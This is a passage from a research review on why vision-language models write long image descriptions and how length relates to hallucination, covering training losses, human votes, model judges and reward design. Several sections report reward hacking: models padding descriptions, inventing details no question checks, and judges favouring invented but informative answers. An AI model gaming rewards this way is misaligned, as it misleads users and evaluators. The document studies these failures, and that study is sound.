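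The car park description has eight sentences, so training on it teaches the model to continue after the first seven and stop after the eighth. A model that could not distinguish between the full stops would learn a stop probability of 1/8 at each and write eight sentences on average. A one-sentence COCO caption has no earlier full stop, so training on it only teaches the model to stop after the first sentence.

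The loss does not depend on whether the model can make out what the rest of the caption describes. If a bicycle is too small for the vision encoder to pick up, the caption still mentions it, so the model learns to keep writing about things it can't see. Yue and colleagues consider this an important source of hallucination.

### Leaving the stop token out of the loss

Their remedy changes the softmax at every position where the caption continues. The sum in the denominator leaves out the stop token:

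p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j except the stop token

In the car park example, the probability of "In" becomes 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The loss is 0.56 however likely the stop token was, so training no longer directly lowers the stop token's probability. At the end of the caption, the loss is calculated as before, so the model still learns to stop.

Yue and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for one more pass over the 23,000 descriptions with this loss and tested it on 500 COCO photographs. The average description shrank from 100.6 to 79.7 words. CHAIR-S, the share of descriptions with at least one absent object, fell from 50.0% to 40.2%, and CHAIR-I fell from 15.4% to 12.3%. Recall dropped slightly, from 77.1% to 75.7%. Of the objects that the original model mentioned and the retrained one left out, 72% were not in the picture. When they continued training with the ordinary loss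 instead, hallucination fluctuated around its original level, so the improvement came from the changed loss, not the extra training.

The ordinary loss is still useful because it directly lowers the stop probability, which the changed loss does not. Under the changed loss, a model that could not tell which full stops should end a description would eventually stop after its first sentence. LLaVA-1.5's stop probability rose and then levelled off, at least within one pass over the data. The original LLaVA did worse when Yue and colleagues used the changed loss for its entire instruction training. Its descriptions shrank from 57.8 to 36.1 words, and recall fell from 64.8% to 55.9%. An equal mix of the two losses gave 42.7 words and 57.5% recall, so the model still lost a good deal of correct content.

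### Caption length is not the whole cause

Another experiment by Yue and colleagues shows that average caption length is a poor predictor of how much a model will write. They left the loss alone and removed some of LLaVA's instruction data. For each training example, they used an already trained model to compute two scores:

- S_pos = −log p(stop) at the end of the answer, which is high if the model didn't expect the answer to end there
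- S_neg = −Σ log(1 − p(stop)) over all other positions, which is high if the model wanted to stop but the text continued

Training examples with a high S_pos teach the model to stop, and those with a high S_neg teach it to continue. Yue and colleagues ranked the data by S_neg − S_pos, removed a fifth of it, and trained LLaVA on the rest.

| Data removed | Average length of training data | Average length of descriptions |
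|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 |
| A random fifth | 178.2 | 68.9 |
| The fifth that most discouraged stopping | 168.2 | 45.5 |
| The fifth that most encouraged stopping | 176.8 | 100.6 |

Removing the examples that most encouraged stopping barely changed the average length of the data, yet the descriptions became 74% longer. Each result comes from a single training run, and removing a random fifth of the data added 11 words, so small differences in the table could be chance, but the increase to 100.6 words is too large to dismiss that way. Description length seems to depend on how often the training text continues where the model would tend to stop, which can differ greatly between two datasets with the same average length.

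The rest of the training also affects length. LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and another open model, MiniGPT-v2, all learned from data that included the same 23,000 descriptions. But in tests by Yue and colleagues, their seven-billion-parameter versions wrote an average of 57.8, 100.6 and 87.2 words, respectively.

### Models that stop too soon

Short captions cause the opposite problem. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva worked with two versions of BLIP-2 and with PaliGemma, a small model from Google. All three had learned from COCO captions to write about ten words. Their language models had originally been trained on text alone and could produce much longer texts. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suspected that the short captions had only suppressed this ability, and tried to recover it without using any long captions.

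In this method, the model writes a caption for a COCO photograph, and training then lowers the probability of the stop token that ended it. The loss, log p(stop), includes no reference text and no reward for good content, so it doesn't guide what the model writes in the extra space. The method trains only the connector, in very small steps, because larger steps made the output degenerate.

On three collections of images, the average description grew from 10–12 words to 21–39. Much of the added text made the descriptions more specific. When retrieval software was given PaliGemma's description, it picked the right photograph out of 1,000 street scenes 27% of the time before the change and 59% afterwards. The new details were often worked into the sentence rather than added at the end. For example, PaliGemma's caption about two children hugging in front of a Christmas tree was still a single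 sentence after the change, but it also mentioned a house with lights behind the tree.

Errors increased as well. On COCO photographs, object recall rose from 43.8% to 60.8% for the version of BLIP-2 built on the language model T5, while its CHAIR-I tripled from 2.4% to 7.3%. PaliGemma gained only three points of recall, and its CHAIR-I rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. These error rates are probably too high, since Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva checked objects only against the short human captions, which leave out many things in the pictures. But a second measure, which also uses an object detector, got worse for all three models.

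As a simpler baseline, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blocked the stop token while the model was writing, which produced long but incoherent text. PaliGemma wrote several short captions of the two children one after another, the last of them in capitals, and the other version of BLIP-2 added fragments of web markup. On the collection with 136-word human descriptions, GPT-4 rated the coherence of PaliGemma's captions at 3.57 out of 5 for the original model, 3.23 after retraining and 1.37 with the stop token blocked. The incoherence had little effect on scores from CAPTURE, which compares details without regard to how the text reads. The original model scored 31.0, compared with 41.5 after retraining and 40.0 with the stop token blocked.

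Blocking the stop token was not enough to produce a longer description. A model trained to write one-sentence captions has not learned how to continue after the full stop, so it starts another caption. Retraining also changed the words before the full stop, which set up a longer sentence from the start.

### How much the captions explain

Both studies kept the same captions and changed only how training treated the stop token. Descriptions became about a fifth shorter in one study and two to four times as long in the other. This is good evidence that description length depends partly on when a model learns to stop from its training captions. Without such experiments, one could have argued that models trained on long captions write more only because they recognize more.

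The studies by Yue and colleagues and by Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva are weaker evidence about how much of the length in current models comes from captions. The models they tested date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Dense captions are still a large part of newer training recipes such as Molmo2's, so the same pressure against stopping probably persists. But the tested models learned mainly by imitating text, while most leading models also receive preference or reward training, which can raise or lower the probability of stopping.

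## Why voters, judges and reward models push answers longer

Preference training depends on judgments about which of two answers is better, made by people or by models acting as judges. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, which then scores the VLM's answers in further training. If the people or judge models tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the VLM.

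### What voters reward

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people can upload a picture, send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) published 30,000 of these comparisons, covering 17 models and about 14,000 users. The votes date from 2024, so the models are now old.

To rank the models, Chou and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise results into ratings. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

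P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher wins 73% of the time. The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

These strengths mix the quality of a model's answers with their style. To separate the two, the researchers added style terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

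Each z is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text. Its coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning, after adjusting for the models' strengths. The table gives the coefficients for length and for the number of named entities, such as people and places.

| Type of request | Length | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
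| All requests | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Recognizing people, places and objects | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Captioning requests, which ask only for a description of the picture, have the highest length coefficient of all eight categories. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win 61% of captioning votes, compared with 57% of votes overall. Layout mattered far less than length in captioning, where the coefficients for bold text, lists and headers are all between −0.04 and 0.07.

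Chou and colleagues suspect that length matters so much in captioning because most models get the main content of a picture right. Voters marked both answers as bad in 11% of captioning comparisons, compared with 31% for homework. When neither answer has an obvious fault, people have to choose on other grounds, and one of the easiest differences to notice is that one answer contains more.

Chou and colleagues raise the possibility that some developers may be "preference hacking", or training models to write long or nicely formatted answers because these win votes. InternVL2, an open model, ranked ninth overall but seventh for captioning, and it fell in most categories once the style terms were included. Its answers were unusually long for a model of its class.

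### What a vote can show

The votes reflect some shared judgment. PhD students who judged a sample of the same comparisons agreed with the original voters 72% of the time, leaving out ties, and with each other 77% of the time.

But the length coefficient does not show that length itself won the votes. Each model has its own strength term, so the coefficient mostly reflects how votes shifted when the length gap between two models was larger or smaller than usual. In those cases, the answers may also have differed in other ways. For example, a model that refuses a request writes a short answer and usually loses, and a longer description may include a correct detail that the shorter one lacks. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the content constant.

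A vote also shows only which of two answers someone prefers. If a 300-word description beats a 150-word one, the voter may still have wanted 40 words. Reading the answers side by side probably also favours the longer one, because voters see that the shorter one leaves out details, such as the colour of a wall, which they might not have missed if they had read it alone.

People on Chatbot Arena are often trying out models, so they may put up with more text than someone who needs to know what is in a picture. Chou and colleagues point out that their data contain few examples of visual assistance for blind people. They also stress that the votes measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

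Kapur and colleagues found a preference for specific descriptions, which is consistent with the low coefficient for named entities in captioning. "A tabby asleep on a blue sofa" is much more specific than "a cat", but it doesn't name a person or place.

### Judges that barely use the picture

Votes take time to collect, so developers often ask a VLM to choose between answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examines how much such judges rely on the image. The researchers gave six models a question, an image and two answers, and measured how often each model chose the answer people had preferred. They then repeated the test without the image.

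On the larger of two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On the other, removing the image lowered its agreement from 61.1% to 57.9%. No model's agreement fell by more than about four points on either benchmark, and two models agreed with people slightly more often without the image on the larger one. Since guessing would give 50%, most of the judges' agreement above that level seems to have come from the text.

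The usual instructions for judges may contribute to longer answers. The criteria are accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a judge needs the picture only to assess accuracy. The researchers grouped the other four under "informativeness", which they describe as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. Informativeness bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the more informative answer, even when the image contradicts it.

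In one example, a model judged two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the picture did not show the name. The other gave a name and claimed that it appeared on a bench. The model chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, it said that the picture did not show the name.

To measure the bias, the researchers first had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and without considering whether the answers were true. Human annotators agreed with these decisions in more than 90% of a sample. The researchers then divided the pairs into two groups and compared the judge's accuracy:

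informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one

On the larger benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. The second figure is well below chance, so GPT-4o usually chose the more informative answer even when it was worse. Its overall accuracy was still 66.5% because such pairs made up only 32% of the benchmark. Always choosing the more informative answer would have matched people's preferences in the other 68% of pairs, slightly more often than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was given the picture.

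That comparison also shows that people usually preferred the more informative answer. The bias therefore exaggerates a human preference, and it is harmful when the extra information is wrong.

The 59 points probably overstate the preference for information. Pairs in which the less informative answer is better often require the judge to spot a visual error, which is hard for a model with poor vision. The researchers argue that judges often know the right answer, but they give examples and don't report how often this happens. The formula also treats human choices as unbiased, and the researchers had corrected some of those choices themselves.

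### What remains when the lengths are equal

More informative answers tend to be longer, so the judges might simply be favoring length. In one of two checks on this, the researchers calculated each judge's length bias with the same kind of subtraction, comparing pairs where people preferred the longer answer with pairs where they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, a little over half its informativeness bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 9.9 points, against an informativeness bias of 40.6.

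To make the answers about equally long, the researchers also told GPT-4o to pad the shorter one with repetition and wordier phrasing but add no information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell by about a quarter, from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7.

The remaining 44.6 points could be somewhat too high, because a judge may mark down a padded answer for being repetitive, which would look like a preference for the other answer's information. Still, the result suggests that telling judges to ignore length may not be enough to fix them, since a description that invents three objects in few words can still beat one that mentions only what is there.

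The proposed fix, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image before comparing them. The judge removes or rewords claims that the image does not support, merges the corrected versions into one text, and compares the original answers with that text. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points.

A simpler method had the judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. This also reduced the bias, but GPT-4o's overall agreement fell to 65.1% because the judge rejected true details that its answer had left out. In one case, it rejected an answer for correctly mentioning where a sign stood. BIRCH avoids this problem by building the reference from the candidates' details.

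BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison in the one model where this was measured. It also only partly solves the problem. Where people preferred the less informative answer, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

### Good rankings from poor verdicts

Judges are better at ranking models than at choosing between single answers. CapArena, the collection of human comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, has an automatic version in which a VLM replaces the human voters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CCCaption* that the VLM compares a model's descriptions with those of three baseline models in 600 contests, giving +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. They note that the resulting rankings correlate strongly with human preferences.

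This is compatible with the poor results for single pairs, because many mistakes cancel out over 600 contests. A shared preference for length would also raise agreement with the human ranking, since always picking the longer description already comes fairly close to it. Agreement on rankings is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks the picture.

The rankings also seem to depend on how researchers run the test. CapRL-3B is a small model trained to write descriptions from which a reader can answer questions. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Tang and colleagues gave it an average score of 17.6, compared with −6.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model from which it was trained. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, got the opposite order from their run of the test, with −50.6 for CapRL-3B and −34.0 for the original model. (This is a different group from the inventors of DCScore.)

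The two papers may scale their scores differently, but that would not reverse the order. CapRL-3B's descriptions were three times as long as the original model's. Although judges often prefer longer answers, a plausible explanation is that one judge rewarded the extra text and the other penalized it.

### From preferences to a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or a judge has chosen one. Its usual loss is

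L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the request with its picture, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and r is the score. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each model.

Suppose that the longer answer won 60% of the training pairs and that the reward model could distinguish answers only by length. The loss is lowest when the longer answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That is a small advantage, but the next stage trains the VLM to get the highest score it can. Between two otherwise equal answers, the longer one always scores higher, although people preferred the longer answer only 60% of the time. A VLM can also lengthen almost any answer much more easily than it can improve it.

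The finding comes from work on text-only models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training.

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, measured the effect in a VLM. They trained a reward model on data from several sources, including human votes on answers about pictures and GPT-4o's choices. To keep the model from equating length with quality, they removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. They then used the reward model to train a chat model, and repeated the process with those pairs left in.

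| | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the length constraint | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without it | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

Without the constraint, answers were 32% longer and scored higher on all four benchmarks, which test open-ended chat and instruction following and use a model as the judge. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to judges that favour longer answers even when the added details are unnecessary. They kept the constraint because they cared more about the user's experience than about benchmark scores.

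The constraint lowered the model's leaderboard score but kept most of the gain from training. The model scored 37.5 on WildVision before reward training. Training with the constraint added 37.1 points, and training without it added only 1.6 points more. The constraint therefore did little to limit what else the model learned from the reward model.

Zang and colleagues also had the constrained model write four answers to each request and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Average length rose only from 274 to 283 tokens, yet it outscored the model trained without the constraint on three of the four benchmarks, including WildVision, where it reached 77.7. Better scores evidently did not require much longer answers, although with this method the model has to generate four times as many.

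Zang and colleagues assume, without testing this with readers, that people would prefer the 274-token answers. That is reasonable, but some of the extra 87 tokens may have been useful.

### Why a reward for answerable questions invites padding

Several research groups now train models specifically to write descriptions, using rewards that do not depend on a judge's overall impression. The model makes several attempts at describing the same picture, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

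*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that resembles another group's test, CaptionQA. A text-only model answers questions from the description, and the reward is the share it gets right over eight draws from the available questions, with the options shuffled each time. To ensure that the questions require the picture, the researchers kept only those that a VLM answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

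They chose the question-based reward after trying two VLM judges, which pushed length in opposite directions. One judge had been trained on short captions written for image generators and gave higher scores to shorter descriptions, so the descriptions shrank throughout training until the model wrote only ":description". The other, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to wordy answers, and the model learned to write long passages with little connection to the picture. On benchmarks that test how well a reader can answer questions from the descriptions, the first judge lowered the average score from 39.9 to 38.4, while the second raised it to 42.5 and the question-based reward raised it to 48.3.

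But this reward also encourages the model to keep writing as long as the next sentence has some chance of helping. The model writes without seeing the questions, so any further detail might answer one. Irrelevant details don't lower the reward, and false ones lower it only if they mislead the reader on a question.

This is what happened in training. When Yang and colleagues used no length penalty, descriptions kept growing until more than 30% of them ran into the token limit and were cut off. The extra text contained a lot of repetition. The researchers therefore added a length term to the reward:

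- 1, if the description has at most 2,048 tokens
- 1 − (length − 2,048) / 1,024, if it has between 2,048 and 3,072 tokens
- 0, if it is longer

A description of 2,560 tokens thus gets 0.5. With this term, length settled into a stable range, and video descriptions were shorter but scored about as well on several benchmarks. Training also ran about 9% faster.

The 2,048-token limit is very high. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wordiest model in the CapProbe test, averaged only 561 tokens per picture. The length term is constant below the limit, so it prevents runaway text but does not favor a 200-token answer over a 1,500-token one.

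When Tang and colleagues rewarded answers alone, the reward kept rising in the later stages of their training runs while the share of correct statements dropped markedly. They conclude that the model was making up details that none of the questions covered.

Their own method, CCCaption, adds a reward for correctness, for which a VLM checks the description's separate statements against the image, much as in DCScore. The total is

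R = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness, with α = 0.05

where completeness is the share of questions answered correctly. Correctness gets most of the weight because errors are fairly rare, so this part of the reward varies little between descriptions. The formula has no length penalty, but it makes careless padding expensive.

Each reward did poorly alone. On OCRBench, a benchmark about text in images, the untrained model's descriptions supported correct answers to 50.2% of the questions. Training for correctness alone raised the descriptions' accuracy score but lowered this figure to 40.5%. Training for completeness alone lowered it to 47.9% and slightly reduced accuracy. Training with both rewards raised it to 55.3% and improved accuracy.

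### When saying less pays

A reward for correctness can favour short descriptions. Suppose a description scores k/n when k of its n statements are true. Adding a statement with probability q of being true changes the expected score to (k + q)/(n + 1), which is higher only if q is greater than k/n. A model that has made nine true statements out of ten should therefore add another only if it is more than 90% sure, and it will often be less sure than that about small and distant objects.

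Ye and colleagues designed their BalCapRL reward with both dangers in mind. It combines three scores:

- precision, the share of statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the picture
- recall, the share of statements in a reference description by GPT-5-mini that the new description covers
- a language score for clarity, fluency and coherence

The pointing rule targets padding that a simple truth check can miss. Without the rule, the model described three stone blocks with remarks about balance, tranquillity and the enduring beauty of nature. Its descriptions were longer than those produced with the full method, but a reader could answer fewer questions from them than from the untrained model's descriptions.

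The length penalty sets the language score to zero unless ρ, the length of the description divided by the length of the reference, lies between a lower and an upper limit. Any length within these limits is allowed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B under different versions of the penalty. The paper's tables give average lengths without a unit.

| Length penalty | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
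|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 131 | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| None | 81 | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 |
| Gate with upper limit only (3) | 80 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| Gate from 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| Gate from 0.5 to 2 | 203 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| Gate from 0.5 to 3 | 313 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 |

Without a penalty, the descriptions became 38% shorter than the untrained model's. An upper limit made no difference because the descriptions were far below it. A lower limit of half the reference length stopped the shrinking. A length penalty can therefore make descriptions longer, although the term usually suggests a cap.

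The shorter descriptions were not clearly worse. Their DCScore fell by 4.3 points, but their CaptionQA and CapArena scores rose slightly. Raising the upper limit from 2 to 3 increased the average length by 110 but the CaptionQA score by only 0.6 points. The CapArena score fell sharply, so at least that judge did not reward everything the model could add.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may have shortened its descriptions to avoid hallucinations. This fits how precision is calculated, but another of their experiments points to a second cause. When they removed the language score, they also removed the length limit, because the gate works only through that score. Average length rose to 375, almost three times the untrained model's, even though the precision reward was still in place. Precision alone therefore cannot explain the shrinking. The language score probably contributed a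 good deal, perhaps because a short text has fewer chances to become repetitive or confused.

### The same model at five lengths

Every row below starts from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the rewards can be compared. Ye and colleagues measured all the lengths on the same test.

| Training reward | Average length |
|---|---|
| No further training | 131 |
| Questions answered from the description (CapRL-3B) | 403 |
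| Precision and recall | 375 |
| Precision, recall and language score | 81 |
| The same three scores with a gate from 0.5 to 2 | 203 |

CapRL-3B also differs from the others in its training pictures and other settings, so the reward may not explain all of the difference in the first comparison. The last three rows come from a single research group using the same method, and their averages range from 81 to 375. Whether reward training makes descriptions longer or shorter depends on the reward, and a change that seems unrelated to length, such as adding a score for fluent writing, can reverse the effect.

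This could help explain why leading models' descriptions differ so much in length. In the CapProbe test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions were about two and a half times as long as GPT-5.5's, while the longest average for this single small model was about five times the shortest. Different rewards could easily produce the gap between the leading models, but so could different training captions, and outsiders can't tell which without details of the companies' training.

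## How error rates change with length

A longer description usually contains more errors, even if the model is equally accurate throughout. It is less obvious whether the added statements are also wrong more often than those a shorter description would include.

### If every mention had the same chance of being wrong

If each mentioned object has the same independent chance p of being absent from the picture, a description with n mentions has np errors on average, and the two CHAIR scores are

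- CHAIR-I = p
- CHAIR-S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Mentions | Errors per description | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10% | 88% |

CHAIR-I stays flat here, so a rise in it suggests that mentions in longer descriptions are less reliable. Solving the second formula for n gives the number of mentions that would produce a given pair of scores:

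n = log(1 − CHAIR-S) / log(1 − CHAIR-I)

Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it helps in reading the experiments.

### Early experiments with the maximum length

In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign that length matters. They gave mPLUG-Owl, one of the first open VLMs, the prompt "Describe this image." and raised its maximum answer length in steps. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 33.1% at a limit of 128 to 35.7% at 256, 35.9% at 512 and 37.0% at 1,024.

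The same pattern could appear even if the model's accuracy per statement stayed constant, since the score counts answers with at least one error. A higher limit only lets the model finish text it would otherwise have broken off, which can add an error to an answer but can't remove one. In addition, the language model that judged the answers by comparing them with human captions agreed with human labels only 61% of the time.

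Fu, Xie and colleagues later found that LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR scores also rose with the maximum number of tokens (*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). Neither experiment controlled the actual length of the answers.

### Twelve models and 25 requests

For *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 12 models describe 256 COCO photographs in response to 25 requests, from "Describe the image in one sentence" to "Provide an elaborate and comprehensive analysis of this image." The models date from around 2023, and only one, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision, was a commercial product. For each model and request, the researchers calculated the average length in words and both CHAIR scores. They then fitted a straight line through each model's 25 points.

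CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I both rose with length for all 12 models. The correlation with length was at least 0.91 for CHAIR-S in every model and ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for CHAIR-I. For every ten additional words, CHAIR-I rose by about half a percentage point for Gemini-Pro-Vision and about two points for Otter, which had the steepest increase.

CHAIR-I rises with length, so the larger number of object mentions can't fully explain the rise in CHAIR-S. When asked for "a concise sentence", InstructBLIP, an open model, wrote 11 words on average, with a CHAIR-I of 0.96% and a CHAIR-S of 1.56%. When asked to describe the scene "in great detail", it wrote 100 words, and the scores rose to 16.7% and 58.2%. If the error rate had stayed at 0.96%, a description would have needed about 90 object mentions to reach a CHAIR-S of 58.2%. At 16.7%, it needs only about five. The additional mentions therefore explain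 only a small part of the increase in CHAIR-S.

InstructBLIP's short sentences may have been unusually accurate because developers often train models on COCO. But the pattern also appeared on NoCaps, which is less common in most models' training data. The same two requests gave a CHAIR-I of 4.5% and 20.7% there. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also reports roughly ten times as much hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones.

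### Why models have to be compared at equal length

With x for the average length in words, the fitted lines for InstructBLIP and LLaVA are

- InstructBLIP: CHAIR-I = 0.138x − 0.407
- LLaVA: CHAIR-I = 0.054x + 6.135

| Words | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 40 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 60 | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| 80 | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 11.5% |

The lines for InstructBLIP and LLaVA cross at about 78 words, where 0.084x = 6.542. InstructBLIP makes fewer errors per mention in descriptions shorter than that, and LLaVA makes fewer in longer ones. For CHAIR-S, the lines cross at about 57 words.

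Two models given the same request may write descriptions of different lengths, which makes comparing their error rates unfair. When Wei and colleagues asked for "a thorough account of what is depicted", InstructBLIP wrote 12 words and LLaVA wrote 87. Their CHAIR-I scores were 1.3% and 9.7%, so LLaVA's error rate looks about seven times as high. But InstructBLIP's trend line for error rate against length predicts 11.6% at 87 words, which is higher than LLaVA's score.

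Averaging over many requests doesn't solve the problem either. InstructBLIP's average CHAIR-I over all 25 requests was 6.0%, against 8.8% for LLaVA, but InstructBLIP answered ten of them in only 11 or 12 words.

LeHaCE, the method Wei and colleagues propose, takes each model's score from its line at a chosen length. It also reports the line's slope, which shows how quickly the error rate grows as the model writes more. A single score at 20 words would not show that InstructBLIP's CHAIR-I grows more than twice as fast as LLaVA's.

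The method also makes results depend less on the choice of requests. Across different sets of five requests, the standard deviation of mPLUG-Owl2's average CHAIR-I was 33% of its mean, compared with 4% for the LeHaCE score. Three requests were often too few to fit a reliable line.

Wei and colleagues justify fitting a straight line by showing that more complicated curves gave less stable scores. This is weak evidence that the relationship is linear, because curves with more parameters nearly always vary more when fitted to few points. The relationship also can't stay linear indefinitely, since InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S line passes 100% at 198 words. Many current models write more than that when asked for detail, and these lines are of little use for estimating error rates in descriptions of 300 or 400 words.

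Comparing captions of equal length is just as important when judging a method meant to reduce hallucination. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several such methods. VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 53% to 36%, but it also shortened captions from 96 to 78 words and did not improve CHAIR-I. The paper's own method lowered CHAIR-S to 29% and CHAIR-I from 15.3% to 13.6%, with captions of 88 words.

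Training can have a much larger effect on length. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one way of choosing preference pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B produced preferred answers about half as long as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. Such a model may have a low hallucination score mostly because it describes so little.

### How the wording of a request changed length

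In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, response length also depended heavily on small differences in wording. mPLUG-Owl wrote 101 words in response to "Describe this image." and 20 in response to "What objects or subjects are present in the image?", although the second request asks more directly for the picture's contents. The table gives averages over all 12 models, calculated from their individual results.

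| Request | Average words | Range across models | Average CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image in one sentence. | 22 | 10–44 | 5.6% |
| What objects or subjects are present in the image? | 26 | 16–61 | 7.8% |
| Provide a caption for this image. | 37 | 10–70 | 7.5% |
| Describe this image. | 72 | 43–101 | 12.2% |
| Describe this image in detail. | 83 | 60–102 | 12.9% |
| Provide an elaborate and comprehensive analysis of this image. | 98 | 61–135 | 13.9% |

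Adding "in detail" to the prompt "Describe this image." lengthened the descriptions by only 11 words on average. These models responded to the shorter prompt almost as they did to a request for detail, which is good evidence that they wrote at length without being asked. It doesn't show that current models do the same.

### Length is not the only influence

Wei and colleagues conclude that the request affects hallucination only indirectly, through the length of the description. Their own data include some large exceptions. LLaMA-Adapter-v2, another open model, wrote 85 to 88 words in response to each of these three requests:

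| Request | CHAIR-I on COCO | CHAIR-I on NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Can you describe the scene in the image in great detail? | 8.5% | 16.7% |
| Give a thorough account of what is depicted in this image. | 13.1% | 22.6% |
| Describe this image. | 19.4% | 25.0% |

The order is the same on NoCaps, where the descriptions had 82 to 86 words, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording probably also changed what the model wrote about. Gemini-Pro-Vision's longest descriptions, at 135 words, had a lower CHAIR-I than its 80-word ones (7.2% versus 9.6%).

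The correlations are high partly because each point is an average over 256 pictures, which hides most of the variation between individual descriptions. CHAIR also depends on complete annotations. If annotators overlooked a small cup in the background, CHAIR counts a correct mention of it as an error. Such mentions are presumably more common in long descriptions, which could explain some of the measured rise.

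Experiments that change length without changing the request give stronger evidence of cause and effect. When Yue and colleagues changed how LLaVA-1.5 learned to stop, its descriptions became 21 words shorter and its CHAIR-I fell by 3.1 points. That is about 0.15 points per word, well within the range Wei and colleagues found. The size of the effect may be different in newer models.

### Newer models and other ways of counting errors

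*HalluCXR* (2026) tested VLMs, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on chest X-rays. Longer answers contained hallucinations more often. When an answer with a hallucination and an answer without one are picked at random, the answer with the hallucination is longer 78% of the time, and 90% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash.

When the researchers divided the answers into fifths by length, the share with a hallucination fell from 59% in the shortest fifth to 35% in the second, then rose to 75%, 93% and 97%. The first figure is high because of short answers from a single model, BiomedCLIP.

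Most of the rise from 35% to 97% could occur even if statements in long and short answers were equally accurate. At constant accuracy, that rise would require about 8.5 times as many statements. Answers in the longest fifth had at least 1,881 characters, compared with 173 to 413 in the second fifth. Length is still a useful warning sign, because a doctor has to check every statement in an answer, but these figures do not show that individual statements in long answers were less reliable.

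Error counts per unit of length come closer to answering that question. *EVA-Cap* (2026) describes a model for captioning videos with sound. Training with a reward for covering more events lengthened its captions from 633 to 748 tokens. The error rate barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1 per thousand tokens, so the average caption went from about 5.2 errors to 6.1. Adding a reward for precision then shortened the captions and reduced total errors, but the error rate rose to 8.9.

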